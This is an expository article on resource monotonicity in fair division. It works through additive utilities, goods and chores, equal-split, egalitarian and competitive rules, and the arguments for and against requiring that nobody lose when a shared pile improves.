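# Resource monotonicity in fair division: how adding or removing goods and bads should affect everyone's welfare

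## Goods, bads and rules for dividing them

Fair division is the study of how to share things that several people own in common and have equal claims to. Siblings may need to divide inherited heirlooms, for example, or flatmates a week of cooking, cleaning and shopping. Moulin (2018), in *Fair Division*, a talk for a lay audience, dates the formal theory to 1948, when the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus published a model of cutting a cake; economists took up the subject in the late 1960s. Much of their work is proposing conditions that a method of division should meet and finding out which methods meet them. One such condition, resource monotonicity, requires that nobody end up worse off when there is more of what people want or less of what they would rather avoid.

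### The model

A group of $n \geq 2$ agents must divide a pile containing one unit of each of finitely many items. Assuming one unit of each loses no generality, since the choice of unit is arbitrary. Items are divisible, which is natural for land, money or hours of work, and less so for a grandfather clock, although heirs can share one by taking turns. An allocation gives each agent $i$ a fraction $z_{ia}$ of each item $a$, and the fractions of each item add up to one.

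Agents differ in what they care about. The simplest way to describe this is with additive utilities: agent $i$ attaches a fixed value $u_{ia}$ to a unit of item $a$, and the utility of a share is the sum of value times amount,

$$U_i = \sum_a u_{ia} z_{ia}.$$

With additive utilities, an heir who puts 60 points on the piano and 40 on the rug gets 70 points from half the piano and the whole rug. Spliddit, a free website that computes fair divisions, collects preferences this way, asking each visitor to spread 1000 points over the objects. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues defend this simplification on practical grounds in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2017), the source of most of the results on additive utilities below. They argue that finding out how objects complement one another for a given person is already hard with six objects and unworkable with ten. However, the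 model cannot represent a pair of candlesticks worth more together than the two are worth apart.

Only the ratios between an agent's numbers matter. Doubling all of them leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so an heir gains nothing by inflating every number by the same factor, and two agents who each have a utility of 4 may not be equally happy.

A good is an item that every agent wants more of, or at least does not want less of. A bad burdens whoever receives it, and nobody can throw it away. Besides household chores, Bogomolnaia and colleagues list teaching loads, job shifts, noxious facilities that a group of cities must place somewhere, and cuts that managers must spread over their departments. For bads, the numbers $u_{ia}$ measure disutility as a positive number, so less is better. The ban on throwing things away matters much more for bads than for goods, because flatmates free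 to leave the dishes unwashed would have no division problem, while heirs who want more of everything will hand out the whole estate anyway.

Dividing bads differs from dividing goods, even though a bad can be restated in terms of a good. Doing a quarter of the ironing, for example, is the same as enjoying three quarters of an exemption from it. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017), where "manna" means the items to be divided, explains why the two problems still differ. Among $n$ agents, there are $n-1$ units of exemption from each chore to hand out, and no agent can use more than one of them. Ordinary goods have no such individual cap, and the paper traces the differences between the two problems to it.

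### An example with two agents

One small problem will serve for both cases. Two agents share one unit each of items $a$ and $b$, with these numbers:

| | item $a$ | item $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 1 | 4 |
| agent 2 | 4 | 1 |

Bogomolnaia and colleagues use it for bads, but the numbers work equally well for goods. If the items are heirlooms, agent 1 would much rather have $b$ and agent 2 would much rather have $a$. If they are chores, agent 1 finds $b$ four times as tiresome as $a$, and agent 2 finds the reverse.

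The obvious division gives each agent half of every item, and so a utility or disutility of $\tfrac12(1+4) = \tfrac52$. This treats the agents equally but is wasteful, because both can gain by trading. If the items are goods, agent 1 can trade its half of $a$ for agent 2's half of $b$. Each agent loses ½ and gains 2, so agent 1 ends up with all of $b$, agent 2 ends up with all of $a$, and the utilities rise to (4, 4). If the items are bads, the agents should trade the other way, so that agent 1 does all of $a$, agent 2 does all of $b$, and the disutilities fall to (1, 1).

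An allocation is efficient if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The outcomes (4, 4) for goods and (1, 1) for bads are efficient, but the half-and-half split is not. Thomson (2007) points out in the survey *Fair Allocation Rules* that with a single good, every way of handing it out is efficient and equal division is the natural choice. With several goods and differing tastes, equal division is usually inefficient.

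An efficient division can still be unfair. Giving both heirlooms to agent 2 is efficient, with utilities (0, 5), because any change that helps agent 1 hurts agent 2. Giving both chores to agent 2 is also efficient. Symmetry singles out (4, 4) and (1, 1). Swapping the names of the agents and the names of the items leaves the table unchanged, so a method that treats the two agents alike must give them equal numbers.

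### Tests of fairness

Most problems are not symmetric, and they call for tests that apply whatever the agents' tastes. The mildest in common use is the fair share guarantee, by which each of the $n$ agents does at least as well as with $1/n$ of every item. In symbols,

$$U_i \ge \frac1n \sum_a u_{ia} \ \text{(goods)}, \qquad U_i \le \frac1n \sum_a u_{ia} \ \text{(bads)}.$$

The fair share is each agent's minimum utility when dividing goods and maximum disutility when dividing bads. In the example it is 5/2 for each agent in both cases, so the utilities (4, 4) for goods and the disutilities (1, 1) for bads both pass the test. For goods, the test also allows every efficient division from (5/2, 35/8) through (4, 4) to (35/8, 5/2). For bads, it allows every efficient division from (5/8, 5/2) through (1, 1) to (5/2, 5/8).

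The guarantee compares each agent's share with an equal division. Bogomolnaia and colleagues treat it as almost indisputable. Thomson is a little more careful and warns against calling it "individual rationality", as many economists do, because that phrase presupposes that agents are entitled to equal division.

A more demanding test is no envy, which the economist Duncan Foley proposed in 1967. It requires that no agent prefer another agent's share to their own. With additive utilities, no envy implies the fair share guarantee. By agent $i$'s own values, the $n$ shares add up to the value of the whole pile, so their average value is $1/n$ of the total. If $i$'s share is at least as good as each of the others, it is at least as good as this average. With two agents, the fair share guarantee also implies no envy, since an agent who has at least half the value has at least as much as the other.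 This does not hold with three or more agents. For example, one of three agents can value their own share at a third of the total and another agent's share at half.

### Three rules

A division rule assigns one or more allocations to every combination of agents, preferences and pile. It is single-valued if it gives each agent one definite welfare level in every problem. A single-valued rule may still leave a choice between several allocations, provided that every agent is indifferent between them. Single-valued rules are useful in practice because a rule that returns several outcomes, some better for one agent and some for another, leaves the agents to bargain over which to choose.

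Equal split gives everyone $1/n$ of every item, whatever their preferences. It meets the fair share guarantee exactly, and no one envies anyone else because all the shares are identical. But as the example showed, it can waste a great deal.

The egalitarian rule, which goes back to the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, starts from the observation that raw utilities are not comparable between people but fractions are. For each agent, take the utility of their share and divide it by the utility they would get from the whole pile. The rule picks an efficient allocation at which this fraction is the same for everyone:

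$$\frac{U_i}{\sum_a u_{ia}} = \frac{U_j}{\sum_a u_{ja}} \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

In the two-agent example the whole pile is worth 5 to each agent, so the common fraction is 4/5 for goods and 1/5 for bads. An efficient allocation with equal fractions always exists for bads, but it may not for goods. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give a case with three agents, where the first likes only $a$ and the other two like only $b$. Efficiency requires giving all of $a$ to the first agent, whose fraction is then 1, while the other two cannot both get more than ½. Equalising the fractions would mean wasting half of $a$, which would benefit no one. The rule therefore raises the lowest fraction as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, which here splits $b$ equally between the second and third agents.

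The competitive rule uses an imaginary market to divide the items. For goods, every agent has a budget of 1 in a currency that has no other use, and the item prices sum to $n$. Each agent buys the share they like best among those that cost at most 1. An allocation is competitive if, at some set of prices, these purchases exactly use up the items. In the example, a price of 1 for each item works. Agent 1 gets four units of utility per coin from $b$ and one from $a$, so agent 1 buys $b$. Agent 2 buys $a$, and nothing is left over.

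For bads, the market becomes a labour market in which the price of a chore is a wage. Instead of spending at most 1, each agent must take on work worth at least 1, and picks the least burdensome share that meets this requirement. *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (2026) has each agent minimise disutility subject to earning a set amount, with the agents together taking on every chore in full. Bogomolnaia and colleagues add the proviso that a chore's wage is zero if some agent does not mind it at all, so that nobody earns credit for work that is no burden to them. Without this proviso, some inefficient allocations would count as competitive. In the example, wages of 1 for each chore lead agent 1 to do $a$ and agent 2 to do $b$.

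The rule is fair because all agents have equal budgets. All the shares cost the same, so each agent could have bought any other agent's share, and nobody envies anybody. Each agent could also have bought the fair share, since $1/n$ of every item costs exactly $n/n = 1$.

The egalitarian and competitive rules agree in the two-agent example because it is so symmetric. They differ in one of Moulin's examples, where Ivan, Dimitri and Yulia divide 40 units of $a$ and 80 units of $b$. All three value a unit of $a$ at 1; a unit of $b$ is worth 3 to Ivan, 2 to Dimitri and 1 to Yulia. At equal prices, the competitive rule gives Ivan and Dimitri 40 units of $b$ each and Yulia the 40 units of $a$. The egalitarian rule gives Ivan about 36 units of $b$, Dimitri about 38, and Yulia all of $a$ plus about 6 units of $b$, so each gets about 38 per cent of what the whole pile is worth to them. Ivan then envies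 Dimitri, who has more $b$. However, Yulia, who values the two goods equally, does better under the egalitarian rule, where her share is worth about 46 to her, than under the competitive rule, where she gets only her fair share of 40.

More generally, whenever equal split is inefficient, the egalitarian rule leaves every agent strictly better off than their fair share, while the competitive rule can leave someone exactly at it. The fairness tests alone are therefore not enough to choose between the two rules. The egalitarian rule still creates envy when the same numbers are read as disutilities. Yulia gets about 36 units of chore $b$ and would rather have Dimitri's 30.

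### Prices and the product of utilities

For goods, the competitive rule can also be described without prices. The competitive allocations are exactly those that maximise the product of the agents' utilities, $U_1 \times U_2 \times \dots \times U_n$, according to a theorem that goes back to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale in 1959. In the two-agent example, the product is 16 at (4, 4), 6.25 at equal split and zero if one agent takes everything.

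The core of the argument is an inequality that Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, an earlier version of the 2017 paper, derive in a few lines. At the competitive allocation agent $i$ turns a budget of 1 into utility $U_i$, and buys only items that yield the best available rate per coin. No item can beat that rate, so $u_{ia}/U_i \le p_a$ for every item $a$ with price $p_a$. Now take any other allocation $z'$, with utilities $U'_i$:

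$$\sum_i \frac{U'_i}{U_i} = \sum_{i,a} \frac{u_{ia} z'_{ia}}{U_i} \le \sum_{i,a} p_a z'_{ia} = \sum_a p_a = n.$$

The $n$ ratios $U'_i/U_i therefore average at most 1. Non-negative numbers with an average of at most 1 have a product of at most 1, so the product of the $U'_i$ cannot exceed the product of the $U_i$. The two products are equal only if every ratio is 1, so each agent gets the same utility in every competitive allocation of goods. The rule is therefore single-valued. It is also efficient, because making one agent better off and nobody worse off would raise the product, and standard convex optimisation methods can compute its outcome.

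Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that the theorem extends beyond additive utilities to all concave utilities that scale in proportion to the bundle, but fails for the general preferences in economics textbooks. It also fails for bads. With bads, each agent seeks the lowest disutility per unit of wage, so the inequality flips and the ratios average at least 1. Their product can still fall to zero, which happens when one agent does no work. A single problem with bads can also have several competitive outcomes.

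## What resource monotonicity requires of a rule

Suppose the heirs find another painting in the attic, or the flatmates hire someone to do the ironing. The rule then divides all the goods or chores that are now there from scratch. Resource monotonicity is a condition on how each person's new share compares with the old one.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues define it by taking items away. Let $B$ be a part of the pile $A$, and let $U_i(A)$ and $U_i(B)$ be the utility (for goods) or disutility (for bads) that a rule gives agent $i$ in each case. The rule is resource monotonic if

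$$U_i(B) \le U_i(A) \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

whatever the agents' preferences and whichever items disappear. The inequality is the same for goods and bads but its meaning reverses. If the items are goods, nobody may gain when the pile shrinks. If they are bads, nobody may end up with a heavier burden when the pile shrinks. (The 2017 paper prints the inequality for bads the other way round, which would be right for negative utilities but not for disutilities. The accompanying words, which describe a smaller pile of bads as good news, make the intention clear.)

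In their paper on dividing mixtures of goods and bads, Bogomolnaia and colleagues cover both cases with one definition, counting bads as negative utility. One problem improves on another if the only difference is that it has more of one item that nobody dislikes, or less of one item that nobody likes. A rule is resource monotonic if no improvement hurts anyone. The same then holds for larger changes made up of several improvements. If the painting turns up in the same week as the ironing disappears, neither change may hurt anyone, so the two together may not either. The definition does not cover changes in items that some people like and others dislike.

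### Why the requirement can fail

When a good is added, everyone could keep their old share and someone could take the new item. When a bad is removed, everyone could keep the rest of their old share. In both cases, some allocation leaves nobody worse off than before, but a rule might choose a different one that makes someone worse off.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, give an example using cut-and-choose. Alice cuts a cake into two pieces that she values equally, and Bob takes the one he prefers. The cake has four slices at first, and then a fifth is added at the right-hand end.

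| | slice 1 | slice 2 | slice 3 | slice 4 | new slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With four slices, Alice cuts in the middle and Bob takes the right half, worth 6 to him. With five, Alice has to cut after the third slice to get two pieces worth 3 each to her. Bob values each piece at 5, so he is worse off with the larger cake. He likes the new slice, but he loses more from the change in where Alice cuts.

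Removing a bad can also hurt someone. In the earlier example with two agents, both the competitive rule and the egalitarian rule give chore $a$ to agent 1 and chore $b$ to agent 2, with disutilities (1, 1). If $b$ is removed, both rules split $a$ equally. Doing all of $a$ has a disutility of 1 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2, so the disutilities become (½, 2). Agent 2 is worse off than with both chores. Leaving all of $a$ to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2 would make neither worse off than before, but agent 1 would then do more than a fair share of the remaining chore.

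Equal split is resource monotonic because each agent gets $1/n$ of whatever is there, so adding a good or removing a bad never lowers anyone's utility. A rule that always gives everything to the same agent is also resource monotonic. When goods are added, that agent gains and the others still get nothing. Resource monotonicity therefore guarantees neither efficiency nor fairness, and it becomes hard to satisfy when a rule must also be efficient and give fair shares.

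### Choices in the definition

The 2017 definition for goods or bads concerns removing whole items, while the one for mixed piles concerns changing amounts, for example from ten hours of cleaning to nine. Removing a whole item is the special case in which the amount drops to zero. Conversely, one can relabel the ten hours as two items, one of nine hours and one of a single hour, and remove the smaller. With additive utilities, relabelling doesn't change which combinations of utilities the agents can reach. Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that the competitive and egalitarian rules depend only on these combinations, so the two definitions are equivalent for those rules. They could differ for a rule whose outcome depends on how the pile is divided into items.

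The inequality is weak, so people may stay as well off as they were. Requiring everyone to gain would sometimes be impossible. Suppose one heir cares only about the rug and the other only about pianos, and each already has everything they like. If a second piano turns up, no rule can make the first heir better off.

Resource monotonicity compares each person's utility before the change with the same person's utility after it, not their fractions of the total. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai say explicitly that a fall in someone's relative value is not a violation. An heir whose share goes from 70 points out of 100 to 80 points out of 200 drops from 70 per cent of the total to 40 per cent, but the heir's utility has still risen. The definition also does not compare one person with another, so one heir may gain enormously while the rest gain nothing.

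The agents and their preferences stay the same when resources are added or removed. With additive utilities, this means each agent values the remaining items as before. Thomson uses a more general version, in which each agent has a fixed ranking of all possible bundles and only the amounts available vary. An upright piano can then be worth less to someone who also has a grand piano, even though that person's preferences haven't changed.

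Thomson also describes a weaker condition, which the economists John Geanakoplos and Barry Nalebuff studied in 1988. It requires that when the pile of goods grows, nobody receives less of every good than before. This is easier to check because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but it still allows people to end up worse off. A rule can meet the condition even if someone loses most of their favourite good and gets a little more of another.

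### Rules with several outcomes

A single-valued rule gives one outcome for each pile, so it is clear which outcomes to compare. If a rule allows several outcomes, we must also choose which of them to compare. Bogomolnaia et al. and Thomson both compare every outcome the rule allows for the larger pile with every outcome it allows for the smaller one.

The definition includes the case in which the two piles are identical, since a pile is at least as large as itself. If a rule allows two outcomes for the same pile, each has to be at least as good as the other for every agent, so all agents must be indifferent between them. As Thomson notes, the requirement therefore forces a rule to be single-valued in welfare terms. The competitive rule for bads can have several outcomes with different disutilities, so it fails the requirement even when the pile of chores stays the same.

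One may feel that this is the wrong reason to fail. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai adopt a weaker definition, on the grounds that only one of the permitted allocations will ever take effect, and that whoever is in charge can pick a suitable one. They split the requirement in two:

- A rule is upwards resource monotonic if, for every outcome it allows with the smaller cake, it allows some outcome with the larger cake at which nobody is worse off.
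- A rule is downwards resource monotonic if, for every outcome it allows with the larger cake, it allows some outcome with the smaller cake at which nobody is better off.

A rule is resource monotonic if it passes both the upwards and downwards tests. A single-valued rule that passes one also passes the other, but a rule that allows several divisions may pass only one. Suppose a rule for sharing coins between two people splits two coins 1–1, and allows either 2–2 or 4–0 when there are four. It passes the upwards test because 2–2 is available after two coins are added, and both people prefer it to 1–1. It fails the downwards test because removing two coins from 4–0 leads to 1–1, which makes the second person better off.

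If no rule satisfies the weaker definition, then no rule satisfies the stronger one. A rule that satisfies the weaker definition can still fail the stronger one, unless the rule is single-valued.

### Related conditions

Several other conditions go by similar names, and some of them are easy to confuse with resource monotonicity.

Population monotonicity concerns what happens when people join or leave while the resources stay fixed. If someone joins a division of goods, nobody who was already there should gain, and if someone leaves, nobody who remains should lose. For bads the directions reverse, since a newcomer can take on part of the burden. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that a well-known method for sharing a cake fails this test. A knife moves across the cake from left to right, and the first person to think that the piece behind it is a fair share calls out and takes it. In their example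 Alice calls first, then Bob, and Carl is left with a piece worth 40 to him out of a total of 60. If Bob leaves before they start, a fair share becomes half the cake. Carl then calls first and takes a piece worth 30 to him, which is less than he got when Bob took part.

Own-endowment monotonicity applies to people who bring their own property to a market. It requires that a person not end up worse off when their property grows. A market can violate this. For example, a farmer's larger harvest may lower the price of wheat so much that the farmer can afford less than before. Thomson cites a 1974 example by Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg, and notes that a person in this position could gain by destroying some of what they own. Resource monotonicity applies instead to items that belong to everyone, and requires that nobody end up worse off when goods are added.

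The economist Ehud Kalai's condition concerns bargaining problems, which economists describe only by the combinations of utilities that a group can reach and by what happens if the talks fail. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, characterised a solution that moves everyone's gains up together in fixed proportions. Behind it is the requirement that nobody lose when the set of reachable combinations expands, for whatever reason. This is stronger than resource monotonicity, because more goods or fewer bads always expand the set, but other changes can expand it too. Suppose that two heirs divide items with these values:

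| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| heir 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| heir 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

If the pile consists of $a$ and $b$, the competitive rule gives each heir the item they like, with utilities (1, 3). If $c$ then replaces both items, the heirs can still match or beat any pair of utilities they could reach before, because they can divide the 4 points from $c$ however they like. But the competitive rule splits $c$ equally, with utilities (2, 2), so heir 2's utility falls from 3 to 2. This violates Kalai's condition but not resource monotonicity, because $c$ replaced the old items instead of being added to them.

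House monotonicity belongs to apportionment, the problem of dividing seats in a parliament among states according to their populations. It requires that no state lose a seat when the total number of seats grows. The United States Congress once used a method that gave each state its exact proportional share rounded down, then gave the leftover seats to the states with the largest remainders. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai recount that, under this method, a larger Congress would have left Alabama with fewer seats. This became known as the Alabama paradox, and it was one reason legislators changed the method. The current method avoids the paradox, but can give a state a number of seats other than its exact share rounded up or down. House monotonicity is resource monotonicity for identical, indivisible items divided among claimants with different entitlements.

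The broadest of these ideas is what Thomson calls the replacement principle. When circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible, either nobody should lose or nobody should gain. The principle applies even to changes that are neither for the better nor for the worse. If one heir's tastes change, for instance, either none of the other heirs should lose or none of them should gain. The competitive rule fails the principle in the swap of $a$ and $b$ for $c$, because heir 1 gains and heir 2 loses.

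An efficient rule that satisfies the replacement principle is also resource monotonic. When the pile improves, the principle requires everyone's welfare to move in the same direction. Suppose nobody gained and at least one person lost. The agents could then return to their old shares, minus any removed bads, and give any new goods to whoever wants them. This would make someone better off and nobody worse off, so the rule's choice would not have been efficient. Therefore, nobody's welfare can fall when the pile improves.

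### Where the requirement comes from

Thomson credits the formal definition to his own 1978 paper, work by the economist John Roemer in 1986, and a 1988 paper by Youngsub Chun and Thomson. The 1978 paper came a year after Kalai's article on bargaining, and the two lines of work are closely related. In *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988), Chun and Thomson apply solutions from bargaining theory to a stock of goods to which all agents have equal rights, and ask whether everyone benefits when the stock grows. Roemer also formulated a version for production, in which nobody should lose when technology improves.

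In *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988), Hervé Moulin and Thomson proved that, for general preferences over goods, no efficient rule can both be resource monotonic and leave everyone at least as well off as under equal division.

Mathematicians studying cake-cutting took up the requirement later. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai know of no paper before theirs that explicitly defined it for cakes. They found that the cut-and-choose example also shows that four other classic procedures fail, because all of them divide that cake in the same way. The 1988 theorem was about goods and relied on preferences that additive utilities exclude. Bogomolnaia and colleagues asked the same question about additive utilities, for both goods and bads.

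## The case for resource monotonicity and the objections to it

Equal split is resource monotonic but often wasteful, so a rule can have this property without being a good rule. The arguments for the property are based on common ownership, solidarity, and the concern that without it, people who would gain from a loss of shared resources may be tempted to sabotage them.

### Common ownership

Bogomolnaia and colleagues argue in their paper on mixed piles that the agents own the items in common and that welfare should be "comonotonic to ownership". Spelled out, this ownership argument has three premises.

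1. The agents own the pile together and have equal claims to every item in it.
2. When the pile improves, each agent's ownership becomes worth more, or at least no less.
3. Each agent's welfare should be comonotonic with what the agent owns.

Two quantities are comonotonic if they never move in opposite directions. Taxi fares are comonotonic with distance, for example, if a longer ride never costs less. The three premises imply that nobody's welfare should fall when the pile improves.

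Because of its first premise, the argument applies, for example, to heirs whose parents left no will, but not to business partners who put in different amounts of money.

The second premise explains why adding goods and adding bads should have opposite effects on welfare. Each of $n$ equal owners of the pile owns $1/n$ of every item, and people can own liabilities as well as assets. Suppose three siblings inherit a debt of 12,000 euros, so each owes 4,000. If the creditor writes off half, each owes 2,000 and all three are better off. Adding a good and removing a bad both make ownership more valuable, so in both cases everyone's welfare should rise or stay the same. When a bad is removed, this means nobody's disutility should go up.

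The argument depends most on the third premise. If everyone received $1/n$ of each item, welfare would automatically follow ownership. But an efficient rule lets people do better by trading what they care less about for what they care more about. An agent's welfare is then the value of the fair share plus a gain from trade. Improving the pile never lowers the value of the fair share, but it can reduce the gain from trade. The third premise requires that the total never fall when the pile improves.

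Equal ownership is also the usual reason for the fair share guarantee. But no efficient rule satisfies both that guarantee and resource monotonicity in every problem when people may need goods in combination, or when only bads are being divided.

### Solidarity

The solidarity argument is based on luck rather than property. It holds that nobody should benefit from a loss to the whole group or be harmed by a gain to it. The same idea underlies the replacement principle, which implies resource monotonicity for efficient rules.

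Gugl and Leroux (2009), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, illustrate the case for resource monotonicity with two brothers, Jack and Bill, who share a collection of toys and other small items. Their parents replace a whip and a knife with a bucket and a shovel. If this leaves one brother better off and the other worse off, the parents may appear to have a favourite, so they would rather delight both or disappoint both. Gugl and Leroux think that governments may have the same concern about changes to parental leave or family taxation, which could set members of a household against each other. They also make the practical argument that people are unlikely to agree on a way of sharing if they can foresee a change that would hurt some of them and benefit others.

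Like the replacement principle, the solidarity argument applies only when nobody in particular is responsible for the change. If one flatmate breaks the dishwasher, the others may reasonably refuse to share the extra washing-up. Resource monotonicity allows the culprit to do all of it, because it requires only that nobody gain from the extra chore. Similarly, an heir who spends weeks searching the attic may keep most of what turns up, as long as the others don't lose. But a division rule depends only on the agents, their preferences and the pile, so the group would have to settle blame and reward separately.

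### Sabotage

If a rule is not resource monotonic, then in at least one problem someone would be better off with a worse pile, and so has a reason to make it worse. Bogomolnaia and colleagues mention that people could do this by sabotaging the discovery of new goods or by adding bads.

Both can happen in the earlier examples. Under cut-and-choose, Bob's piece was worth 6 to him before the fifth slice was added and 5 afterwards, so he would rather throw the new slice away than let Alice cut the larger cake. In the example with two chores, agent 2 has a disutility of 2 when only chore $a$ needs doing and 1 when $b$ does too, so agent 2 has a reason to create chore $b$, for example by dirtying the oven if $b$ is cleaning it.

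Chen and Maskin (1999) make a similar point about production in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*. They consider two people who bargain over inputs and then use them privately. If an improvement in one person's technology can make the other worse off, the bargaining rule may give each a reason to damage the other's equipment when they have the opportunity.

This argument has the advantage of not relying on any view about fairness. But it matters only when people have the opportunity for sabotage and know enough to use it. If an executor lists the whole estate before the heirs enter the house, nobody can hide a painting. Bob also has to predict where Alice will cut. A resource monotonic rule removes only the motive for destroying goods or hiding them permanently. An heir who hides the painting and later sells it can profit even under equal split.

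### Sharing a single resource

All three arguments apply to a simple case with one divisible resource. Suppose Alice gets a utility of $x^2$ from $x$ units and Bob gets $3x$. Bob benefits equally from every unit, while Alice benefits more from each unit than from the one before. Such increasing returns are plausible. Moulin (2002) points out that one antibiotic pill does no good but twenty may cure a patient.

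One possible rule maximises total utility. If there are $t$ units and Alice gets $x$ of them, the total is

$$x^2 + 3(t - x).$$

As a function of $x$, the total is a parabola that opens upwards, so it is highest at one end of the range, where one person gets everything. The total is $3t$ if that person is Bob and $t^2$ if it is Alice, so the maximum gives everything to Bob when $t$ is below 3 and to Alice when $t$ is above 3.

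Another rule equalises the two utilities by solving $x^2 = 3(t-x)$. The table compares the results.

| | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising the total: Alice's utility | 0 | 16 |
| Maximising the total: Bob's utility | 6 | 0 |
| Equalising: Alice's amount | 1.37 | 2.27 |
| Equalising: Bob's amount | 0.63 | 1.73 |
| Equalising: utility of each | 1.88 | 5.18 |

If the rule maximises total utility, Bob loses everything when the supply doubles, so he has good reason to block growth. He would do best with a supply just under 3 units. If the rule equalises utilities, both gain, but total utility is lower. With 4 units, it is about 10 instead of 16.

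Moulin gives a similar example and uses a picture to explain why equalising utilities is always resource monotonic when there is a single resource. Water represents the resource, and each person has a vessel shaped so that the height of the water equals their utility from that amount. Pipes connect the vessels, so the water settles at the same height in all of them. Adding water cannot lower the level in any vessel.

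Maximising the total violates resource monotonicity here because Alice has increasing returns. Moulin notes that the rule is also resource monotonic when there is one resource and returns are diminishing. It then gives each further unit to whoever benefits most from it, so everyone who receives something ends up with the same benefit from one more unit. A larger supply lowers this common benefit without reducing anyone's amount.

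With several goods, diminishing returns are no longer enough to guarantee resource monotonicity. Gugl and Leroux study rules such as maximising the sum or the product of utilities when goods must be produced. They find that everyone gains or loses together under these rules if the efficient mix of goods to produce doesn't depend on how the group shares them. Otherwise, some people typically gain while others lose.

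### Does anyone have a claim to the old outcome?

A critic may object that people are entitled to a fair division of the pile that exists, not to what a different pile would have given them. Thomson calls requirements that apply to each problem separately "punctual" and those that compare the outcomes of different problems "relational". The critic accepts punctual requirements, such as no envy and the fair share guarantee, but rejects relational ones, such as resource monotonicity.

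The two-chore example shows how strong this argument is. The table compares agent 2's actual share with the fair share before and after chore $b$ disappears.

| Agent 2's disutility | both chores | only $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share | 2½ | 2 |
| Actual share | 1 | 2 |

Agent 2 still gets a fair share, and the fair share itself has become lighter. But agent 2 has lost an opportunity to trade. While $b$ existed, agent 2 could take it from agent 1, who hated it, and hand over $a$ in return. The critic can say that nobody owed agent 2 the chance to benefit from agent 1's burden.

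One reply is that both agents owned the chore that vanished, yet only agent 1 benefits from the group's good luck. Another is that people often choose a rule before they know what they will have to divide. Flatmates who draw up a rota for the year can expect the chores to change, and they may well ask how each change would affect them.

These replies show that comparisons between piles can matter, but not that they should override everything else. Flatmates who choose a rule in advance might accept an occasional loss in return for less work on average. They might also care more about a guarantee that they never do more than a fair share. Holding agent 2's disutility at 1 would break that guarantee for agent 1, who would have to do three quarters of the vacuuming instead of half.

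### A facility that moves

Another objection comes from cases in which a better set of options seems to justify making someone worse off. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, describes a town choosing a site for a public facility, such as a post office. People live evenly spread along a road that runs from A through B, C and D to E, in stretches of 6, 5, 5 and 6 miles. Inner roads also connect B, C and D to a junction X, which is 3 miles from B, 3 from D and 4 from C. Nobody lives on the inner roads, and at first the facility cannot be built there.

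Suppose the town wants to make the longest journey as short as possible, so it puts the facility at C, 11 miles from the people at either end. Then the inner roads become available as sites, and the best site becomes X, where nobody travels more than 9 miles. People at A and E save 2 miles each way, but someone who lives at C now travels 4 miles instead of none. Everyone within 4 miles of C, along 8 of the 22 inhabited miles, has a longer journey than before.

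The town has more options than before, and the rule makes some people worse off, but the move looks reasonable. If the facility started at C, resource monotonicity would require the town to keep it there forever, because any other site is worse for the people who live next to C. That would give them a veto over every improvement for everyone else.

Defenders can reply that a facility differs from a pile of heirlooms or chores because everyone has to use the same site. The town cannot help the people at A without also moving the facility for the people at C. A group dividing items can adjust each person's share separately and spread the benefit of a new good without taking anything from anyone. The example is therefore a good reason not to extend the requirement to every collective decision, but a weaker reason to drop it for division.

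It also shows the limits of equalising. Moulin explains that a rule that keeps everyone's utility equal is always monotonic, because all utilities move together. In the town, utilities are not equal, so the rule can only help the worst-off as much as possible. It does not protect people who were doing better from losing out.

### Does the requirement lead to equal welfare?

Several theorems show that a rule satisfying monotonicity and certain other conditions must equalise welfare. Anyone who rejects equal welfare as an aim could treat these theorems as a reason to reject monotonicity.

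The reasoning is easiest to see with Kalai's bargaining condition, under which nobody may lose when the set of reachable utilities expands. Let $v$ be the highest utility that two agents can both have at once. In a smaller problem where each agent can have any utility up to $v$, regardless of what the other gets, an efficient rule gives each of them $v$. The original problem includes all the same combinations and more, so by Kalai's condition each agent must get at least $v$ there too. If neither can get more than $v$ without pushing the other below it, both get exactly $v$.

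Resource monotonicity is weaker than Kalai's condition, so the argument can fail. Suppose the pile is a single good worth 4 points to each of two heirs, so that $v = 2$. With additive utilities, the smaller problem could consist of two goods, one worth 2 points to the first heir only and the other worth 2 points to the second heir only. Adding goods to these two never produces a pile with just the single good worth 4 points to each heir, so resource monotonicity does not connect the two problems.

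The economist John Roemer closed this gap with a further condition, consistency, in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986). As Chen and Maskin summarise his theorem, a rule for two bargainers that is efficient, symmetric, continuous, resource monotonic and consistent must equalise utilities. Consistency here means that if the goods that only one bargainer likes are handed out first, the remaining goods must be divided as they would be if everything were divided at once.

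This sounds harmless, but Chen and Maskin point out that on the range of problems Roemer considers it implies welfarism. Welfarism means that the outcome depends only on which combinations of utilities are possible, and not on the goods or tastes behind them. They show how strong this is with one unit of a single good:

| Utility per unit | first part | rest |
|---|---|---|
| person 1 | 2, up to ¼ unit | ⅔ |
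| person 2 | ⅔, up to ¾ unit | 2 |

Any division of the good gives these two people utilities that add up to 1. The set of possible utility pairs is therefore symmetric, and an efficient, symmetric, welfarist rule must give each person a utility of ½. Person 1 then gets a quarter of the good and person 2 gets three quarters. Splitting the good in half, which many people would consider the obvious solution, gives utilities of ⅔ and ⅓, so welfarism and symmetry together rule it out.

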